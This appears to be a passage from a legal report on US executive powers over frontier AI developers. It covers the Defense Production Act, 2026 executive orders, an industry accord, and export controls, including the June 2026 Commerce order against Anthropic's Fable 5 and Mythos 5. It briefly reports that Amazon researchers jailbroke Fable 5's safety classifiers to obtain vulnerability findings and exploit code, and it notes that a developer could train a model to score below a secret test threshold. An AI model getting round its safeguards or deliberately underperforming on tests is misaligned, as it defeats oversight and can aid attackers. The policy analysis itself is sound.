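The order also demanded information "on an ongoing basis", whereas earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time. Even those surveys were controversial. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. LawAI treats his remark as evidence of how unusual the 2023 order was, but not as legal authority.

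Critics could also point to section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports from companies. They could argue that because Congress mentioned recurring reports in that statute but not in section 705, the omission suggests that it did not intend section 705 to authorize them. The FTC used section 6(b) in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships.

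The government would start its reply with the text of section 705, which lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" and sets no limit on how often. A duty to keep records is a continuing one, and a quarterly questionnaire can be seen as a series of surveys. The DPA's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure. If the Pentagon or a power company depends on a model, the model's reliability and security against theft are part of the country's industrial capacity. Commerce made a similar argument in its proposed rule. The major questions doctrine would probably not help the developers much, because the rule would have required a few very large companies to file reports.

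The government would probably have won on reports about computing clusters, model weights and security, which resemble what Commerce asks other industries for. Its case for general safety tests was weaker, and it would have lost if it had used section 705 to forbid a release. The argument for collecting test results has since become stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Cyber test results for such a model are plainly relevant to defense.

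### The voluntary review window

The Trump administration responded to Mythos without using section 705. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also told agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

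The order binds federal agencies but imposes no duty on developers. It cites no statute as the source of the president's authority, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer could refuse to take part, or release a model before the government had finished testing. The law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later draft had a 90-day window.

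Developers get few legal protections in return. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days or were careless with trade secrets, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order. It would need another basis, such as a signed confidentiality agreement. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Its ban on licensing therefore limits only what officials can do under the order, and does not stop Commerce from demanding reports under section 705 or requiring an export license.

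Some companies have commercial reasons to cooperate. Tech Times suggests that federal testing could give a developer credibility with banks, hospitals and defense contractors. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concludes that the administration wanted voluntary participation to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

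### Who receives new models

The choice of partners soon became contentious. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen which organizations could use Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. On July 17, 2026, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating who received the companies' new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and adds that the government was working through a program called Gold Eagle. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

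Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can agree to a process and then find that officials treat their own view of the partner list as final. But the June order gives officials no veto, so Anthropic would not violate it by giving Mythos to an American bank that the White House had rejected. Giving Mythos to a foreign partner would be different, because Commerce can require a license for exports.

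Outsiders can't easily check how much choice the companies have, because the administration has kept the framework confidential. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. On September 9, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the cyber test, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold. It is harder to justify for the rules on choosing partners, which determine whether one bank or software company gets a defensive tool before its competitors.

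### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the whole system.

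Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree on what the audit covers. A company that withdrew would face bad publicity but no penalty under the accord.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, and it would have a strong case against a company that falsely told customers it had outside audits. A vaguer promise, such as one to fix problems the auditor finds, would be harder to enforce. Agencies could also write the four commitments into their contracts, or Congress could put them into a statute. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord includes the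 possibility that laws or regulations might later incorporate them.

### The antitrust shield in section 708

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Antitrust law usually allows competitors to agree on how to test a product's safety. But an agreement to delay releases or limit the size of training runs would restrict output, and customers or rival developers could sue. Encouragement from the White House would not be a defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices.

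Section 708 of the DPA lets the government bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement if the president finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense. A company can defend itself in a civil or criminal antitrust case by showing that it acted to develop or carry out the agreement and followed the required procedures. LawAI suggests that developers could use section 708 to share information on dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or agree to pause or pace the growth of training runs.

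The protection depends on a formal process. The official in charge must consult the attorney general and the chairman of the FTC, and the government supervises the meetings. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose. Signing a document at the White House does not meet these conditions, so the signatories of the September accord do not have this protection unless the government puts the accord through the section 708 process.

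That process can be slow. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on munitions, which invoked section 708, took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers that wanted to coordinate after a serious incident would therefore need an agreement already in place. Section 708 is permanent, so they would keep its protection even if the rest of the DPA lapsed. But it cannot force a developer to join, and a pause that left out one leading company might not last long.

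### When a request becomes coercion

A voluntary request can become unlawful if officials back it with threats. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had endorsed. According to the NRA, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten legal penalties to make a private company punish or suppress speech on their behalf.

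To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether she has regulatory power over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. The fact that some of the insurance policies were illegal did not protect Vullo. An official may therefore act unlawfully by threatening a penalty that she could lawfully have imposed.

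Developers could easily show that the administration has power over them. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk before the June order, and later that month it restricted exports of two of the company's models. But that history alone would not make a polite request for 30 days' access a threat. The developer would need evidence that an official had linked refusal to a penalty, such as a message or testimony from someone at a meeting.

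An AI company would also have to show that the government was targeting speech, which limits how useful *Vullo* is to the industry. If officials want to delay a model because it can break into computer networks, they are responding to what the model does, not to an opinion. Anthropic would have a much stronger claim if officials rejected its partners because it had publicly opposed the use of Claude for autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute gave The Register a similar warning, that the partner provision could invite "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

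If speech is not at stake, the developer would have to rely on the limits of the statute behind the threat. Commerce may refuse an export license only for reasons that export law allows. But courts usually review only final decisions, and an official who hints at a refusal has not made one, so a company that gives in at that stage may never get a ruling.

A bank or software company that the government removed from a partner list would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing to seek an injunction, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own reasons to limit who receives a powerful hacking tool, so a rejected partner would have to prove that the government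 made the decision.

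## How export-control law reaches AI models

Export controls bind a company whether or not it consents, unlike the June 2026 review framework and the September accord. A person who willfully exports without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for disobeying a rated order. The controls clearly apply to AI chips and to copies of a model sent abroad. It is disputed whether they apply when a foreign customer only sends questions to a model over the internet. The controls give the government little direct power over what an American company trains and sells at home.

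### The 2018 act and the Commerce Department's rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of "items", meaning goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, make or use something, such as a blueprint or a production method. Congress wanted to restrict exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security, while preserving American leadership in science and engineering. Unlike Title I of the DPA, ECRA has no expiration date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

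*Part 734* of the EAR covers everything in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, BIS can control some items made abroad with American technology or equipment. It can therefore require a license for the sale of a chip that was made in a Taiwanese factory and never entered the United States.

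But most items subject to the EAR can leave the country without a license. To find out whether an item needs one, an exporter first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. In 3A090, the number for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In other entries, D stands for software and E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a license.

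The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient and the use. Even an EAR99 item may need a license if the recipient is on the Entity List, a list of restricted companies and people, or if the exporter knows the item will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

American controls continue to apply after an item leaves the country. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) described a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, or a release of controlled technology to a foreign national outside the United States. The EAR also regulate in-country transfers, in which an item stays in one foreign country but its user or use changes.

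### Chips shipped abroad

Commerce's power over the export of AI chips is settled. Its controls classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip is in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough ratio of performance to chip area. In October 2023, Commerce tightened the controls to cover Nvidia's modified chips and extended them to more countries. It also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

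By late 2026 exporters needed a license to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there were too likely to pass chips on to prohibited users. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales.

Exports that require a license may still be allowed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau. Under its conditions, an exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who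 will use the chips remotely.

### Weights sent abroad

A developer also exports model weights when it copies them to a server in another country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes sending a file. Section 734.18 makes an exception for files with end-to-end encryption, unless the sender intentionally stores them in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. A server must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the exception helps a developer store weights abroad but not serve customers from there.

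Commerce can therefore require a license for sending unpublished weights abroad, but at present it mostly does not. In 2024 LawAI found only narrow AI entries on the Commerce Control List, such as one for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial images. The list now has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so these are probably EAR99. An American developer could normally put them on a server in Germany or India without a license, unless Commerce had told it that it needed one.

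### The weights rule of 2025

For a time, the list had such an entry. A week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The classification covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the 2023 reporting duty. Developers would have needed a license to send these weights to any foreign country.

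BIS wanted developers to store model weights abroad only under strict security, because it reasoned that a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Companies based in the United States or 18 other favored places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could avoid the license requirement if they met BIS's conditions. The rule imposed no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

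The same rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and capped how many most countries could buy. The US chip industry's trade association (SIA, 2025) disputed BIS's claim that the rule addressed only the starkest risks, arguing that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream computing products regardless of their use. The association had a commercial interest in chip sales, but it was right that the chip controls were much broader than the control on weights.

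Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But it did not repeal the text. CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations, still carried the rule's conditions for data centers on August 26, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure which parts remained valid. A developer that sent covered weights abroad in those months was relying on an announcement that a later administration could have tried to disregard.

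BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026. BIS also removed a companion rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce could list weights again by issuing a new rule.

### Weights seen by a foreign employee in California

The deemed export rule treats a release of technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to her own country. According to CustomsMobile, this is the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign. The rule therefore covers a Chinese engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card.

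It is unclear whether the rule covers model weights. It applies to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that a machine runs. Weights are not source code, because a training process sets them and nobody can read them as instructions, so the government would have to argue that they are technology. The AI Diffusion Rule gives that argument some support, because the E in its classification number for weights, 4E091, stands for technology. But BIS also described AI models in the same document as "software programs", which a developer would cite to argue that weights are part of a program's object code.

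Even if weights are technology, an employee can work with a model without receiving them. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists visual inspection and conversation as ways to release technology. But the University of Pittsburgh advises that a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a license, as long as nobody discloses the technology or source code to that person. By the same reasoning, an employee who tests a model by typing questions has not received its weights. An engineer who can copy or modify the weights file is closer to receiving the technology.

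Most developers do not currently need to resolve this question, because releasing EAR99 technology to an employee rarely requires a license. It matters if the government issues an order about a particular model. The National Law Review reported that the directive Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 covered access by the company's foreign employees.

### A foreign customer who only sends questions

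When a customer in Paris uses a model that runs in Virginia, she sends and receives only text, and the weights stay in Virginia. Whether she has received an export is the most disputed of these questions. It also matters most to the companies, because nearly all of their foreign business works this way.

BIS's past guidance favors the companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The guidance was about renting computers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a customer who gets only a model's answers. The AI Diffusion Rule was consistent with this reasoning, since BIS controlled where developers stored weights but did not restrict API access.

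The government could reply that a model's answer may itself contain controlled technology. If a model gave a customer abroad unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part, those instructions would be the kind of information the EAR regulate. The argument is reasonable for that answer, but it does not justify treating every recipe or translation as an export. It would support an order to block certain outputs better than an order to block all foreign users.

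Commerce has another power that does not depend on an item crossing a border. Under § 744.6 of the EAR, US persons, including companies, need a license to support the development or use of missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the military intelligence work of certain countries. LawAI notes that support includes any contract or service that a company knows may assist the prohibited activity. An American developer would therefore need a license to knowingly provide its model to a Chinese military intelligence agency, even if the weights never left the United States. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter warning that a particular activity needs a license under this section. The section covers only a short list of activities, so it would not apply to a French bank that uses a model to summarize contracts.

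### Rented computing power

Commerce has moved further on cloud computing, where the customer rents chips instead of using someone else's model. The October 2023 controls required a license to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing power to China.

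Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the center will give companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Clusters that train frontier models are far larger. BIS counts together linked data centers that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one customer's work among them.

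The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator must get a license even though it has exported nothing. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to keep those customers.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. A data center operator could argue that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had. The government would reply that the rule controls chips, not services, and that officials have long made export licenses depend on how the buyer will use the goods. This argument is strong for new shipments but harder to apply to the Malaysian operator, whose chips have not moved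 or changed owners. But ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so the text supports the government here too. The operator would also have to overcome ECRA's bar on ordinary judicial review.

BIS has a weaker case when it claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. It now says that an older section of the EAR required a license when a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center's chips, and it has told violators to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A company facing a penalty could cite BIS's earlier guidance in court and argue that it had no fair warning.

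The November rule could also limit access to models. It covers indirect access to computing power, and WilmerHale reads it to include a data center whose customer uses the chips to provide AI models to a company in a restricted country. If an American developer served a very large Chinese customer from a data center in Singapore, the chips involved might count toward the threshold. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or content, but not systems that generate content. The rule applies only to hardware sent abroad, so a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia, or queried a model there, would apparently fall outside it.

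### Published technology and open weights

The EAR do not apply to most published information and software. Under § 734.7, software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. Openly released weights normally meet this test. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise required no license for the weights of open models. Oddly, a developer would have needed permission to place closed weights in one guarded data center in India, but could have released the same weights to everyone in the world without it. The practical reason for exempting open weights is that a license requirement achieves little once anyone can download them.

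Developers cannot always rely on this exclusion. A company that shares weights but forbids recipients to pass on copies has restricted further dissemination and may not have published the weights. Selling API access to the public does not publish the weights. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A company loses that exclusion when it decides to keep the results proprietary, so closed frontier models do not qualify.

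It is less clear whether Commerce could stop a developer from releasing weights. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, and LawAI notes that posting non-public data online can count as an export. Commerce might therefore send the developer an is-informed letter before the planned release. The developer would answer that § 734.7 lists posting on the internet as a way to publish, and that publication takes the weights outside the EAR.

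Commerce could also narrow the exclusion by changing its own regulations. It already controls some published encryption software and, since 2020, files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would face a First Amendment challenge from developers who regard computer code as speech. The exception could stop future releases, but it could not recover copies people had already downloaded.

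### Training and sales inside the United States

ECRA gives Commerce no general power over an American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and sells it to American customers, because nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received any technology. The act's stated purposes concern American technological leadership and military threats from other countries, so a court would have reason to doubt an export rule whose real aim was to protect American consumers.

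Export controls can still affect a company's domestic business through its workforce. If Commerce listed the methods used to train frontier models as controlled technology, a developer might need licenses for many of its foreign researchers before they could work on a training run. Reassigning them or waiting for approval would slow the work. Controls on foreign users can also cut off American customers. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality.

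Commerce can also attach conditions to its approval of a company's foreign business. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company that sought general approval for its overseas data centers would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. That condition would have influenced domestic investment even though it formally concerned exports. Commerce could likewise refuse to license a model for foreign customers until the developer had tested it for cyberattack or weapons capabilities, and the developer would then probably run the tests before selling the model to Americans. Such tests fit ECRA's purpose of denying military advantages to other countries, but a demand that the model avoid certain political opinions would not.

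A developer could avoid most of this pressure by giving up its foreign customers and overseas data centers, and by letting only US citizens, permanent residents and other protected people work with its technology. This would be legal, though very expensive for any of the leading companies. The developer could then train and sell a model inside the United States without an export license, however dangerous the model was.

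## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two newest models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after the company tightened its safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce had a plausible argument for controlling the models themselves, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user.

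### Letters to a single company

An is-informed letter applies to one company, whereas most export controls are published rules that apply to every exporter. Under the EAR's rules on prohibited uses, such as weapons programs or foreign military intelligence, a company normally needs a license only if it knows that its product will serve such a use. But BIS can send a company a letter informing it that certain exports carry that risk, and the company then needs a license for them regardless of what it knew before.

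BIS doesn't need a public rulemaking because the underlying rule already exists and the letter only applies it to one company. ECRA also exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments. The requirement therefore takes effect immediately, and the public may not learn of it unless the recipient discloses the letter.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The 2022 letter to Nvidia followed that pattern. In May 2025 Commerce used letters to stop the main suppliers of chip-design software from selling to China without a license, then withdrew them in early July during trade negotiations. All of these letters concerned exports to one or two countries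 or to particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered the whole world.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

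Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research.

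The two sides give different accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

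At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that Anthropic needed an individual license to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

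Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction that the order covered. Anthropic could not send a model out of the United States, move it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person on American soil. Because the order covered this last kind, known as a deemed export, it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these could include researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

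Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night, but its other models stayed online.

### The dispute over the danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention the jailbreak. Officials may also have had another motive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised this with it.

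The company argued that the Amazon technique was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behavior, and not a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. It later tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit demonstration. A ban on Fable 5 does very little to keep this help from Chinese military intelligence if it can get the same help from a Chinese model.

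Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, because defenders had lost the models too.

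Officials could reply that Amazon's demonstration mattered less than the risk it suggested. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model behind a set of filters, and Amazon had shown that someone could get past one of them. A more skilled attacker might get past the rest, and the government could not undo the damage. Hoefer separates two standards a government could apply: controlling a model only if it gives an adversary something new, or controlling any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Commerce never announced which standard it was using. Anthropic's tests are a good answer under the first but almost irrelevant under the second.

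Four House members, two from each party, put 12 questions about the order to Lutnick in a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the order. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and requested an answer by June 26.

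### How Commerce withdrew the order

By then Commerce had begun to relax the order. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had led talks with Lutnick and other officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, according to Fortune (2026). On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organizations, all in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

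On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

By its own account, Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to give the government staff time and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was already doing some of this work. It had also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over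 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which affects American programmers as much as foreign ones.

Anthropic can break these promises without committing an export offense, because Commerce withdrew the license requirement instead of granting a license with conditions. Breaching such conditions would have violated export law. However, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement, and the company knows he can do so at short notice. The June 2 executive order had left early government access to the developers' choice, but Anthropic promised it while its two best models were under an export order, so it is hard to call that promise voluntary in the ordinary sense.

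### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for specific exports if they carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* names Russia, China and Venezuela among these countries. But the order applied to every foreign person in Britain and France, which are not on the list.

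The government's best argument is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted Fable 5 would use a front company in Singapore or a borrowed login in Paris, rather than open an account in his own name from Beijing. Anthropic conceded that it could not reliably verify its users' nationality, so any foreign account might have been his. BIS uses similar reasoning for chips when it requires licenses for sales to countries where middlemen operate. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is mostly skeptical of the order, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk.

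That argument supports a wide order, but probably not one this wide. Almost any valuable product could reach China through a third country. If that possibility justified a worldwide ban, the list of countries in § 744.22 and the limit to "specific" exports would restrict nothing. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or use. Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve.

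Two of the government's choices make the diversion argument harder to believe. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, though a British government agency is unlikely to be a front for Chinese intelligence. The order also covered foreign employees whom Anthropic could identify by name. Commerce exempted them two weeks later and could have done so from the start.

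A court might therefore uphold part of the order. Commerce could defend a license requirement for anonymous accounts, or for customers in countries with a record of diversion. It would struggle to defend the ban on a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office. The rule also concerns military intelligence, so the government could not rely on it simply because criminals might use Fable 5 to attack a bank.

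### The emerging-technology provision

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows Commerce to do this by informing a person that a license is required. Because it does not limit the controls to a list of hostile countries, the order's worldwide requirement is easier to defend under § 4817 than under § 744.22.

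Commerce may use this power only on a technology that the government has first identified as emerging or foundational. In the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four members read the statute as requiring an interagency process with public notice before that identification. They asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it. Commerce sent its order three days after the models' launch and had published no notice about them, so it almost certainly had not completed the process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 specifically.

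Government lawyers could argue that Commerce met the notice-and-comment requirement for AI in general in November 2018, when BIS published a notice listing artificial intelligence among the fields in which it might identify emerging technologies and took public comments. They could also argue that the statute allows interim controls because some threats cannot wait for a final rule. But in that notice BIS only asked the public how it should identify such technologies, and it did not identify large language models, which barely existed at the time. If so general a notice were enough, Commerce could impose export controls on almost any AI product without hearing from anyone who makes or uses it.

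Congress provided for interim controls but kept the requirement to identify the technology first, even in an emergency. Commerce's position is more sympathetic in an emergency, because it could not reasonably take comments for months while a foreign army used a model to attack power stations. But it could instead have used 0Y521, a temporary classification in the EAR that Mayer Brown suggests for the future. Commerce would have had to publish the technical features that made a model dangerous, and other developers could then have seen whether their own models might be controlled next.

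### What a user receives

Both provisions also require that the model be an item export law covers and that the user receive it. The case for control is strongest for the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes a broader government case, in which export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

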